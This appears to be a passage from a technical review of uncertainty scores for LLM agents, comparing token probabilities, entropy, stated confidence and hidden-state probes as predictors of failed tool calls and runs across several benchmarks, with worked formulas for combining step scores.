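Over all ten sets, the correlation between the AUROC of length and the lead of the sum is about 0.9. The sets overlap, so this is weaker evidence than ten separate experiments would be. The claim that length causes the lead is an inference from these figures, but it has a plausible mechanism. Requests for several calls produce long outputs, and the models were less accurate on them (79% to 84%) than on requests for a single call (90% to 92%). The average removes information about length, but the sum grows with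 it, so the sum tends to rank long outputs as more uncertain, which is usually correct on this mixture.

The unanswerable requests are an exception to this pattern. They offer a single function, so the model's calls in response are probably short, and all of them are wrong. Short outputs then fail about as often as long ones, and the sum loses its advantage.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes a more troubling effect of length. If length affects both the uncertainty score and the method that decides which answers are right, AUROC shifts systematically in favour of some scores, and more data won't correct it. That danger seems smaller here because the check compares functions and arguments, with no obvious preference for short outputs. Longer outputs do seem to have been harder. But if an agent's requests all need the same number of calls,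 the sum is unlikely to beat the average by 0.05.

### What refusing the doubtful calls achieves

Refusing the 30% of calls with the highest sum over meaningful tokens raised accuracy from 90% to 95% on requests that needed one call and offered several functions, and from 84% to 90% on requests that needed several calls and offered no useless functions. The largest gain, from 80% to 90%, came on the full mixture with unanswerable requests. Out of every 100 calls on that mixture, an agent would refuse about 13 wrong calls and 17 right ones.

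Even a strict threshold lets some wrong calls through. On the answerable requests, an agent that made only the 10% of calls it was most certain about would get 97% of them right. About one in thirty would still be wrong, which is a lot if the call transfers money.

All of these results come from isolated requests. An agent that works in steps chooses each call based on earlier results, so its mistakes can carry over. The models were also small by current standards. Ye and colleagues note that token probabilities are unavailable for most leading models and that the largest open models were too big for their hardware. Larger models may make fewer errors and assign higher probability to every token they generate, in which case all of these scores would vary less and have fewer errors to predict.

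### Multi-step agents and hidden states

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, compared similar scores on agents that make several calls in a row, using AgentDojo, a benchmark with office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Most of their paper concerns agents under attack, but they also ran the tasks without attacks. They added a hidden-state probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a call will be wrong from the model's internal activations instead of its output. Unlike token probabilities, the probe has to be trained on labelled examples.

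These are the AUROCs for single steps without an attack:

| Score | GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy of the call | 0.718 | 0.799 | 0.736 |
| Average negative log-probability | 0.723 | 0.796 | 0.729 |
| Self-consistency, four outputs | 0.650 | 0.704 | 0.677 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.699 | 0.621 | 0.695 |

The two scores based on token probabilities did best for all three models and differed by at most 0.007. Mean token entropy was slightly ahead for two models and slightly behind for the third, so its small lead over perplexity on the household tasks may not carry over to other agents.

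Bhandari and Lingthep tested self-consistency under less favorable conditions than Ye and colleagues did. With four outputs, self-consistency can take only four values, which leaves many ties. They also drew the three extra outputs at a temperature of 0.7, and on the Berkeley tasks both fewer samples and a lower temperature made semantic entropy a worse predictor. More samples might well have narrowed the gap.

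None of the differences between the probe and the other scores was significant in these normal runs after correction for multiple tests, not even the 0.18 gap for Qwen2.5-7B. The labels also count a step as right only if its calls match the reference in number, order and arguments, so a sensible detour can count as an error. The comparison leaves out steps where the agent should have made a call but didn't, because an action-level score can't catch that kind of failure without call tokens to score.

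Probes did much better in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, where Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained them for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on Berkeley requests that needed a single call. For most models, the AUROC exceeded 0.80 at most layers. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those on models of around 8 billion. Many probes still scored above 0.75 on kinds of error absent from their training data, which suggests that they had learned something more general than a list of typical mistakes.

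The two studies built their probes differently, which could explain much of the disagreement. Bhandari and Lingthep used activations from the last layer, just before the model began its call. Yeats and colleagues used activations from the last token of the finished call, which can also reflect the arguments the model has chosen, and found that the middle to late layers worked best. Yeats and colleagues also used simpler tasks, with no earlier steps to keep track of.

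An AUROC above 0.80 is hard to compare with the 0.77 that Ye and colleagues found for the sum on similar single-call requests, because the models differ and Yeats and colleagues also count malformed calls as errors. Their test sets held only 225 calls each, so if a tenth of the calls were wrong, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.80 would be about 0.06. They didn't compute any token-probability score on the same calls, so it is unclear whether a probe on the middle layers would beat the sum by enough to justify collecting labelled errors for every model.

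## Token probabilities against the confidence a model states

Neither the household comparison nor the function-call tests included stated confidence, the main alternative to token probabilities among scores that need only one run of the agent. There are four arguments for token probabilities: they need no extra computation, they come from the distribution that produced the action, they fit into a mathematical theory, and they separate correct outputs from incorrect ones better than stated confidence does. Experiments have produced conflicting results on the last point.

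### The arguments and their objections

Token probabilities require no extra generation. This is a large advantage over drawing ten samples at every step, but a small one over asking the model to state its confidence, which takes only a few more tokens. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for example, makes stated confidence the final field of each tool call.

One advantage of token probabilities is that reading them doesn't disturb the agent. Asking for a confidence number adds an instruction to the prompt, and the number may join the history on which later actions depend. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) lists "capability dilution" and overconfidence as limitations of such prompts. A developer can avoid disturbing the agent by asking in a separate call after each step, but then the model has to process the history again.

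The second argument for token probabilities is that they describe how often the agent would make each choice. If a model gives two tool names a probability of 0.5 each, an agent that samples at a temperature of 1 would choose each tool half the time. A stated confidence of 90% is generated text, so it need not match any frequency, and the model might state 80% on a second attempt.

One objection to token probabilities is that they reflect the wording of an action rather than its chance of success. Stated confidence also has the advantage that a developer can ask about a particular kind of doubt. At each step, Matsnev had agents give one number for their confidence in the action and another for how much necessary detail the user's request left out. If the second number passed a threshold, the agent asked the user a question.

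Matsnev tested this on household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, and used F1, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well the agents' questions matched the incomplete tasks. Averaged over five models, F1 was 73% higher than for agents that stated a single confidence. The perplexity of an action can't separate these two kinds of doubt.

The third argument is that entropy obeys a chain rule, so Oh and colleagues can add up a run's uncertainty turn by turn. Suppose an agent first chooses evenly between two actions, which gives an entropy of 0.69. After one of them, the next action is certain, and after the other, four actions are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 1.39. The second step therefore has an average entropy of 0.69, and the two steps add up to 1.39, the entropy over the five possible pairs of actions. Stated confidence has no such rule, because the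 success probabilities of single steps don't determine the success probability of the whole run.

The uncertainty summed over a whole run measures how unpredictable the run is, not how likely it is to fail, and it includes observations, which the agent doesn't write. In their own experiment, Oh and colleagues instead averaged the uncertainty of the actions and left out the request and the observations.

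### An early result from a robot arm

The early evidence that token probabilities discriminate better than stated confidence is now mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to split instructions for a robot arm into smaller tasks, such as opening a drawer. After each task, a model judged from a camera image whether the arm had succeeded.

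The researchers compared three scores for that judgement, using the open model LLaVA: the probability of the answer, the entropy over the possible answers, and the confidence LLaVA stated. They used 142 examples, 72 of them successes, and three ways of asking. For each score, they measured the area under the accuracy curve as they rejected the most uncertain answers. They did not rescale this area, so a useless score would have an area about equal to the accuracy before any answers were rejected.

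| What LLaVA had to decide | Starting accuracy, token scores | Area, token probability | Area, entropy | Starting accuracy, stated confidence | Area, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the picture show the expected state? | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| The same, after describing the positions of objects | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Which action comes next? | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

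The first two questions allow only yes or no, so token probability and entropy both depend only on the probability of the more likely answer. They therefore rank the examples identically and give the same area. That area is above the starting accuracy on both questions, though only by 0.02 on the second. The area for stated confidence is well below the starting accuracy on both, so LLaVA's more confident answers were, if anything, less accurate.

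However, the comparison required a confidence number from LLaVA, which produced a usable one in only 46% to 69% of cases, depending on the question. The scores also concerned a verdict on a finished task, whereas an agent's uncertainty score usually concerns its next action.

Zheng and colleagues then let the robot ask a person for help whenever the entropy was too high, which happened in 22% to 32% of checks. On three tasks that people deliberately disrupted, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 26–58% to 76–81%. These figures exclude the checks that people answered, so asking for help at random wouldn't be expected to raise them. Many of the doubtful verdicts probably did have high entropy.

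### Customer service: close to chance for both

Two years later, Oh and colleagues compared both kinds of score on τ²-Bench, the customer service benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, a large open model, each attempted 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks once. At every turn, the researchers recorded the average negative log-probability of the tokens and the entropy over the five most likely tokens at each position. They also asked the model for the probability that its current response was correct. They then averaged each score over all the agent's turns in the run.

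These are the AUROCs for predicting whether a task failed:

| Model and domain | Success rate | Negative log-probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Token probabilities score higher in two rows and stated confidence in the other two, but most of the figures are not far from 0.5, which is what guessing would give. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the highest figure, 0.685, has a standard error of about 0.05. Kimi-K2.5 failed only about four telecom tasks, so the standard errors in the last row are around 0.15 and almost nothing can be concluded from it. The rank correlations between the scores and success were statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 on telecom,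 where stated confidence had the strongest correlation.

Oh and colleagues also plotted how uncertainty changed during the runs. Uncertainty levels in successful and failed runs overlapped throughout, and in the telecom domain uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

Averaging over the whole run may explain part of this weakness. A customer service agent begins by asking for a name or an order number, and its confidence in that question has little to do with whether it later changes the right order. If the last turns contain most of the information about whether the run will fail, averaging them with the earlier turns makes the score less predictive.

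### Search agents at the end of a run

Li, Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing averages with the last step alone. (This is a different group from Li, Duan and colleagues, who measured the effects of intervening at each step.) Their agents ran on five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters and could search Google and visit web pages, making at most 80 tool calls per run.

The questions came from three benchmarks: 200 from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 expert-level, text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted each question eight times, for a total of about 25,800 runs. Another language model compared the final answers with the reference answers. The agents were right 32% of the time on BrowseComp, 50% on the Chinese version and 34% on Humanity's Last Exam.

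Stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows averages over the three benchmarks, calculated from the study's detailed results, in which the overall figure comes out at 0.84:

| Model | Stated, last step | Stated, run average | Perplexity, last step | Perplexity, run average | Highest entropy of any token in the run |
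|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The model's final stated confidence predicted failure better than perplexity and average token entropy in all 15 combinations, whichever of six methods the researchers used to combine scores across steps. The only token score to beat it was the highest token entropy in each step, averaged over the last few steps, which reached 0.82 for Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp, compared with 0.79 for stated confidence.

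Averaging stated confidence over the run, instead of using the last step's, lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.71. This supports the suspicion that Oh and colleagues' averages understated how informative the models' stated confidence could be, although that study used different agents and tasks.

How well perplexity predicted failure depended heavily on the model. On BrowseComp, last-step perplexity had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85 for the two Qwen models and GLM-4.7. For DeepSeek-V3.2, average perplexity on the Chinese benchmark had an AUROC of 0.27, which means that failed runs usually had lower perplexity than successful ones. Reversing the score would have given 0.73, but a developer would have needed labelled runs from that model to know to reverse it.

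The token scores may have predicted less well because they included the reasoning before the action as well as the action itself. Li, Yu and colleagues do not describe separating the two. On the household tasks, perplexity was a better predictor when computed on the action alone.

The researchers also tested measures that compare the answers from all eight attempts, using two of the models. Discrete semantic entropy, which only counts how often each answer occurs, averaged 0.82, while the version that weights answers by their token probabilities averaged 0.67. On Humanity's Last Exam, the discrete version beat stated confidence for both models, by 0.78 to 0.76 for one and 0.82 to 0.74 for the other. On the two search benchmarks, stated confidence beat all of these measures and needed only one attempt instead of eight.

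### Halfway through, no score works well

A score computed at the end comes too late to stop a failing run. Li, Yu and colleagues therefore recalculated each score from partial histories, at every tenth of runs with at least 11 steps. At the halfway point, no score had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% all were below 0.70. Stated confidence had the highest average throughout, but most of its rise to 0.85 came in the last tenth.

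Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one raised the AUROC at the halfway point of a run only from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers trained on five uncertainty measures together did no better than stated confidence alone. Kimi K2.6 had the highest halfway AUROC of the five models, at 0.67. These results depend on knowing when a run is half finished, which is usually impossible while the agent is working.

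The wording of the prompt could have caused this pattern, because the main prompt asked how likely the current search was to produce relevant information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. The researchers therefore tried two other prompts with Qwen3.5-122B on the two search benchmarks. Both asked for the probability that the current path would lead to the correct answer, one during the run and the other in a separate call. The predictions were again weak early on, with a sharp rise at the end.

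The agents were also far too confident. Halfway through, they stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, the average had fallen to 65%. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked coding agents for estimates before, during and after their runs, and its title suggests the same problem. Any threshold on stated confidence therefore has to be set from data.

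### Path switching

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the weak early scores to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one of their examples, the agent has to name a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searches for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters of Nobel laureates, and its stated confidence falls from 70% to 60%. Its confidence is at its lowest, 55%, when it combines the two clues in one search. In the next step it opens a page about Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rises to 95%. An alarm set at 60% would have interrupted the agent shortly before it found the answer.

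The researchers counted switches by searching for 24 word patterns, such as "let me try a different approach". They checked the method against human labels on 200 runs. Almost every switch it found was real, but it missed about a quarter of the real switches. Even so, it found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on the Chinese version and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches.

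If switching breaks the link between confidence and outcome, confidence should become more informative after the last switch. The rank correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark in the five steps before that switch. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

Difficult questions could cause both more switches and less informative confidence, so the researchers repeated the test within groups of similar difficulty, using GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp:

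| Questions | Success rate | Runs with a switch | AUROC one step before the last switch | AUROC five steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 95% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 50% | 86% | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Easy | 91% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The increase appears in every group, so difficulty alone can't explain it. But five steps after the last switch, a run is also closer to its end, where confidence becomes more informative anyway. A better test would compare runs with and without a recent switch at the same distance from the end. Early confidence was also a weak predictor on Humanity's Last Exam, where the researchers detected far fewer switches, so switching is probably only part of the explanation.

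Coding tasks offer some independent support. An agent that changes files can't abandon its earlier work as easily as one that only reads web pages. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the same method found switches in only half the runs, with an average of 2.1. For the three models tested there, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through a run and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. However, commands also return error messages and test results, which could make early confidence more informative even if the agent never changed direction.

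The researchers had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. At the halfway point, GLM-5.1 did better than GLM-4.7's own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.68 versus 0.56. At the end, GLM-4.7's own confidence did better, with 0.93 versus 0.81.

### Restarting after the run or intervening during it

Li, Yu and colleagues then compared two existing methods for using the agent's stated confidence, on two models and all three benchmarks. In the first, AUQ, the agent stops to reflect and make a new plan whenever its confidence falls below 80%. In the second, BrowseConf-Neg, the agent always finishes its run. If its final confidence is below 90%, it starts again from the beginning and is told that its previous answer was probably wrong. It can make up to ten attempts.

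The researchers counted every step against the budget, including reflection and all repeated attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models on all three benchmarks than reflecting did. Accuracy also rose steadily with each additional attempt allowed.

The precision and recall of the two signals help to explain this. These figures are averages over the 15 combinations, in which 62% of runs failed:

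| When and how to flag a run | Share of flagged runs that fail | Share of failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway, confidence below 80% | 68% | 62% |
| Halfway, confidence below 90% | 64% | 96% |
| At the end, confidence below 80% | 95% | 46% |
| At the end, confidence below 90% | 88% | 76% |

An alarm raised halfway through a run is little better than flagging every run. At the end of the run, a threshold of 90% would restart roughly 47 of every 62 failed runs and only 6 of every 38 successful ones. About two-thirds of the accepted answers would then be right, up from 38% without a threshold.

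The experiment compares two complete methods, though, that differ in more than the timing of the signal. A restart clears a long and possibly misleading history, and it includes an instruction to avoid the previous answer. The study has no control that restarts at random or takes the most common of several answers, using the same number of steps. Random deferral provided most of the benefit on the household tasks, so such a control could change the comparison substantially.

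### Why the stated number may win at the end

When an agent states its confidence after the last search, the whole run is in its context. The stated confidence can reflect that one page confirmed the ambassadorship, that no page mentioned the school, and that six searches returned nothing. The probabilities of the answer's tokens also depend on that history, but they measure how predictable the wording is. Once the model has chosen "Francis L. Bartels" as its answer and is copying the name from a web page, each token can have a probability near 1, whether or not the man meets every condition in the question.

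Two results fit this explanation. The final stated number predicted the outcome better than any fixed way of combining the earlier ones, so the model apparently summarized its run better than an average or a minimum could. Also, as the outcome became clear, confidence rose in successful runs, ending 15 points above its average over the first 70% of the run, and fell in failed runs, ending 6 points below that average.

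There may also be a simpler explanation, since some failed runs probably end with the agent having found nothing and plainly guessing. Stating low confidence is easy in those runs, and it would raise the AUROC without showing that the agent can recognize a convincing wrong answer. Calculating the AUROC only for runs that ended with a definite, sourced answer would help separate obvious guesses from convincing wrong answers.

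The advantage also seems to depend on the model. In 2024, LLaVA often couldn't state its confidence as a number, while all five models in *Last Step Matters* gave informative confidence numbers at the end of a run. The older LLaVA result is therefore poor evidence about current agents.

### Which models still reveal their probabilities

Developers can no longer get token probabilities from many of the best models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to remove the settings that request them, for both versions of that model, and to remove the temperature setting. Developers can still draw several samples and compare the text, but they can't raise the temperature to 1.5, which improved semantic entropy on function calls.

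Token probabilities are more available from older OpenAI models, but not always for output in the format an agent needs. In a developer forum thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reported that GPT-5.1 returned token probabilities when its reasoning was switched off, but returned an empty list if the output also had to follow a fixed data format. GPT-4.1 returned them even with the fixed format.

Users report that some of Google's newer models also don't support log probabilities. Google's guide *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to use them on its cloud service. But a user who posted *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* on Google's forum found that they worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash and not with the two newer models. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that the feature had worked earlier but now produces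 an error message that the model doesn't support it. These reports concern the Gemini 3 generation and don't show whether Gemini 4 supports log probabilities.

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through OpenAI's software. According to its 2025 documentation, its servers ignored requests for log probabilities made this way.

Matsnev concludes that asking the model for its confidence is the only practical method for agents, because of such restrictions and the cost of sampling and of labelling runs. This holds for closed models, but anyone who runs an open model can read every token probability, and four of the five models in Matsnev's experiments are open.

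### Scoring the agent with a second model

Researchers can also use a different model to get token probabilities for a closed model's output. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, call their version Speculative Uncertainty, after speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model propose tokens that a large one accepts or rejects. Grotov and Malykh reverse the roles, so the large model writes the text and a small open model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token itself.

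The method has four steps:

1. Train the small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate recorded runs of the agent, so that its probabilities resemble the agent's.
2. For each token in the agent's last three steps, calculate the negative log-probability, the entropy, and the gap in log-probability between that token and the small model's first choice.
3. Summarize these values separately for reasoning and actions, with statistics such as the mean, the maximum and the trend. With the lengths of the two parts, this gives 50 numbers.
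4. Use a logistic regression, fitted on labelled steps, to turn the 50 numbers into a probability that the next action will fail.

The scoring takes about a tenth of a second per step on one graphics processor. The agent was Qwen3-Coder-480B, which fixed real software problems from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. A step failed if its command or tool call returned an error:

| Score | Needs the agent's own probabilities | AUROC |
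|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the agent | No | 0.57 |
| Small model without training on the agent's runs | No | 0.61 |
| Trained small model, reasoning and actions mixed | No | 0.71 |
| Trained small model, reasoning and actions separate | No | 0.77 |
| Average log-probability over the whole run | Yes | 0.65 |
| Average log-probability of the last block of text | Yes | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression on the agent's log-probabilities | Yes | 0.82 |

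The gap between 0.57 and 0.77 exaggerates the weakness of stated confidence, because the 0.77 comes from a classifier trained on labelled failures. The average log-probability of the last block is a fairer comparison because it needs no such training. It reached 0.68, so token probabilities still discriminated better than stated confidence on this task.

Much of the disagreement with *Last Step Matters* probably comes from the difference in what is being predicted. A command can return an error because of one wrong file name or argument, and the model's uncertainty may show in the probabilities of those few tokens. A search agent's final answer can be wrong because of a mistake anywhere in the run. The TerminalBench results also suggest that what is being predicted matters more than the kind of task, since stated confidence predicted the outcome of whole command-line tasks well.

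When an action failed, the small model's entropy had been higher than usual on the reasoning but lower on the action itself, so combining the two parts of the step cancelled part of the signal. A rule that treats high entropy in the action as a warning worked on the household tasks, but here it could flag the actions that were more likely to succeed.

The small model also worked better when trained on the agent's own runs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose token probabilities are hidden, the AUROC was 0.60 without training, 0.69 after training on Qwen's runs and 0.76 after training on Claude's. All these figures come from single experiments without confidence intervals.

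Grotov and Malykh then used the score to block commands that looked likely to fail and have the agent plan again. On SWE-Bench Verified, the share of commands that returned an error fell from 21% to 15%, and the agent used 14% fewer tokens. On DA-Code, a set of data analysis tasks, that share fell from 14% to 6%, and the agent used 19% fewer tokens. The reported rates imply that about 42% of the blocked commands on SWE-Bench Verified, and 59% on DA-Code, would have run without an error.

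The agent's success rate fell from 49% to 44% on SWE-Bench Verified and from 64% to 63% on DA-Code. The five-point drop on SWE-Bench Verified's 500 tasks is about one and a half standard errors if the runs are independent, so it could be due to chance. It could also reflect what counted as a failure. Programmers often run a test that they expect to fail to reproduce a bug, and a gate trained to prevent errors would tend to block that useful step.

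## Failures that leave token probabilities high, and scores for the whole run

Token probabilities can warn of a failure only if the agent's output becomes less predictable when it goes wrong, which doesn't always happen. An agent can assign high probability to a bad action, or spread probability across several good ones. Several methods therefore add other evidence, such as repeated actions, or compare several runs of the same task.

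### Loops

A language model tends to continue patterns in its context, so a command may become more probable each time the agent repeats it. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a "false-confidence" regime in which an agent loops or misuses its tools while its token-level uncertainty stays low. The paper asserts this pattern without measuring it. The household results suggest the opposite, since the judge's rules for a wrong step mostly concerned repetition and wrong steps still had higher uncertainty on the whole. Uncertainty may depend on the kind of loop, because an agent that cycles through six commands still has to pick the next one, while an agent that retries a single command only has to copy it.

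Repetition is common in failed runs, at least with some models. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6-sol to label the errors in 2,857 wrong attempts by three open models at hard academic questions. It labelled 67% of the attempts as containing repetition without progress. On one set of questions, with the same agent software, the rate was 66% for Qwen3.5-27B but 19% for Gemma-4-31B and 16% for Kimi-K2.6.

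### Certainty after long reasoning

Once an agent has written in its reasoning that it will look in cabinet 4, the command to go there mostly repeats what it wrote, so the command's perplexity can be close to 1 even if the choice of cabinet was a guess.

Farzaneh and Simeone tracked this effect in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They cut the reasoning off every 16 tokens, made the model answer at once and computed the answer's log-perplexity. On problems that the model eventually got wrong, the average log-perplexity fell as the reasoning went on. It was still above the threshold for deferring to a larger model when the answer had settled, but below it by the end of the reasoning. An agent that reasoned to the end would have kept its wrong answer instead of asking the larger model.

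With a threshold of 0.088 nats per token, an agent deferred 26% of all problems when it stopped reasoning once its answer had settled (after about 18 tokens), compared with 8% when it reasoned in full (173 tokens on average).

This doesn't prove that reasoning makes perplexity a worse detector. If perplexity falls equally on right and wrong answers, a lower threshold would restore the deferrals without making detection worse. The plot covers only wrong answers, and the experiment includes no AUROC. But the model got only about 15% of the problems wrong with full reasoning, so the drop of 17 percentage points in deferrals probably includes some problems it got right.

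Both versions of the agent were right 85.2% of the time without deferral. Deferral raised this to 89.0% with early stopping and 86.4% with full reasoning, a gain of about 15 right answers per 100 deferred problems in both cases. Random deferral would have gained about 5 per 100, since the larger model was right 90.6% of the time. The gain per deferral usually falls as more problems are deferred, but early stopping matched the gain of full reasoning while deferring three times as many. This is mild evidence for scoring the action early.

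However, early stopping lowered the small model's success rate without deferral from 72% to 62% on a set of short programming problems. Farzaneh and Simeone suspect that overconfidence after reasoning also explains why full reasoning earned less reward on their household-robot tasks, but they tracked perplexity during reasoning only on the maths problems.

### Long wrong runs with low entropy

The software that runs the agent loop, often called a harness, can change how entropy relates to failure. Zhou and colleagues compared models running in three harnesses, OpenClaw, OpenCode and ZeroClaw, with the same models answering directly in a single response. They calculated entropy at each position from only the most likely tokens, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, and averaged it over each run.

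When Gemma-4-31B answered questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images, many of its wrong runs were long and had low entropy if it answered directly or through OpenCode. Through ZeroClaw, wrong runs had higher entropy than right ones on average. Through OpenClaw, the entropy of right and wrong runs largely overlapped. An entropy alarm set using ZeroClaw runs could therefore miss many of the failures under OpenCode.

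On three other sets of questions, entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. A tool result gives the model text to copy and narrows what it will write next, even if the result is irrelevant or the model misreads it. The entropy averages cover the whole output, though, so they are weaker evidence about scores computed on the action alone.

*GraphACM* includes an example of the opposite problem, high entropy without failure. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in all ten runs of a household task that involved putting a saltshaker on a cabinet. It looked around first in five runs and went straight to a countertop in the other five, and an even split between two actions has an entropy of 0.69 nats.

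### Combining the scores of single steps

A score for the whole run has to combine the scores of its steps. Suppose five runs have 20 steps each, with these log-perplexities:

| Run | Mean | Maximum | Last step | Mean of the worst four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 2.0, the rest at 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Every step at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Last step at 1.0, the rest at 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
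| Four early steps at 0.9, the rest at 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Four early steps at 0.3, then a confident loop at 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Each of the first four runs looks riskiest under a different rule. The mean suits failures that come from steady difficulty but dilutes a single bad decision, which the maximum catches. However, the maximum also picks up harmless spikes in uncertainty. If each step has an independent 5% chance of such a spike, the chance of at least one is 40% in a run of 10 steps and 92% in a run of 50. The mean of the worst few steps is a compromise between the mean and the maximum.

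Using the last step's score for the whole run works well if the agent can review the run by then, as search agents apparently did when they stated their confidence. Perplexity at the last step is a poor predictor if the last action is routine, such as a closing message to a customer.

The confident loop scores lowest under every rule. No way of combining step scores can recover a warning that the steps don't contain.

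### Why total entropy is not a probability of failure

The chain rule gives the entropy of a whole run exactly. With c_t as the context before action a_t, and o_{t+1} as the environment's reply, it is

H(run) = H(o_1) + Σ_t [H(a_t | c_t) + H(o_{t+1} | c_t, a_t)]

The first term in the brackets is the agent's uncertainty about its action. The second is the uncertainty about the reply, which the agent's token probabilities don't measure. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the second term by assuming that the agent's actions fully determine the replies. This assumption is reasonable for many Linux commands, which give the same output if the computer starts in the same state. It fails when the agent deals with a customer played by another language model or a website that changes.

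Suppose an agent looking for a knife always opens the fridge first, and the knife is there in half of all kitchens. If the knife is there, the agent takes it and succeeds. If not, the agent always goes to the cabinets and runs out of steps. The agent fails half the time, but the action terms add up to zero because every action is certain. They leave out the environment's replies, which contribute an entropy of 0.69.

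Entropy isn't a probability of failure, even when the calculation includes the replies. An agent that picks each of six equally good cabinets with equal probability has an entropy of 1.79 nats and may never fail.

Probabilities of success for each step don't solve the problem either, even if they are perfectly calibrated. In the coin example from Lin and colleagues, two steps that each succeed half the time can both succeed half the time or never. In general, if two steps succeed with probabilities p_1 and p_2, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, then

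P(both succeed) = p_1 p_2 + ρ √(p_1(1 − p_1)) √(p_2(1 − p_2))

With both probabilities at 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.855 instead of 0.81. For a longer run in which no mistake can be repaired, the exact product uses q_k, the probability that step k succeeds if all earlier steps did. Lin and colleagues derive how far q_k is from the ordinary success rate p_k:

q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

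R_{k−1} is the probability that the run has no errors before step k, and ρ_k is the correlation between having no errors before step k and succeeding at step k. For a step with a success rate of 95% and a correlation of 0.13, the gap is 0.9 percentage points if 90% of runs are still free of errors, and 3.8 points if only 36% are. A weak correlation can therefore have a much larger effect late in a run than early on.

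Positive correlation between steps makes the product of their success probabilities lower than the chance that the whole run succeeds. If the product of an agent's stated confidences is far too high, positive correlation can't explain it, and the stated confidences themselves need checking.

### TRACER: adding repetition and mismatch

TRACER gives each step the highest of four risk scores, so a step can look risky even when its tokens are nearly certain:

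r_t = max(U_t, α D_rep, β D_tool, γ D_user)

- U_t is the average negative log-probability of the step's informative tokens. It leaves out very probable tokens, common words such as "of", and numbers.
- D_rep compares the agent's message or action with its recent ones. For each earlier one, it multiplies similarity in meaning by the share of words they have in common, and it keeps the highest product.
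- D_tool is the difference in meaning between a tool call and the tool's reply.
- D_user is the difference in meaning between the agent's message and the customer's answer.

The weights α, β and γ put the four on a common scale. For a run of N steps, K is a fixed fraction k of N, rounded down but at least 1. The score for the run is

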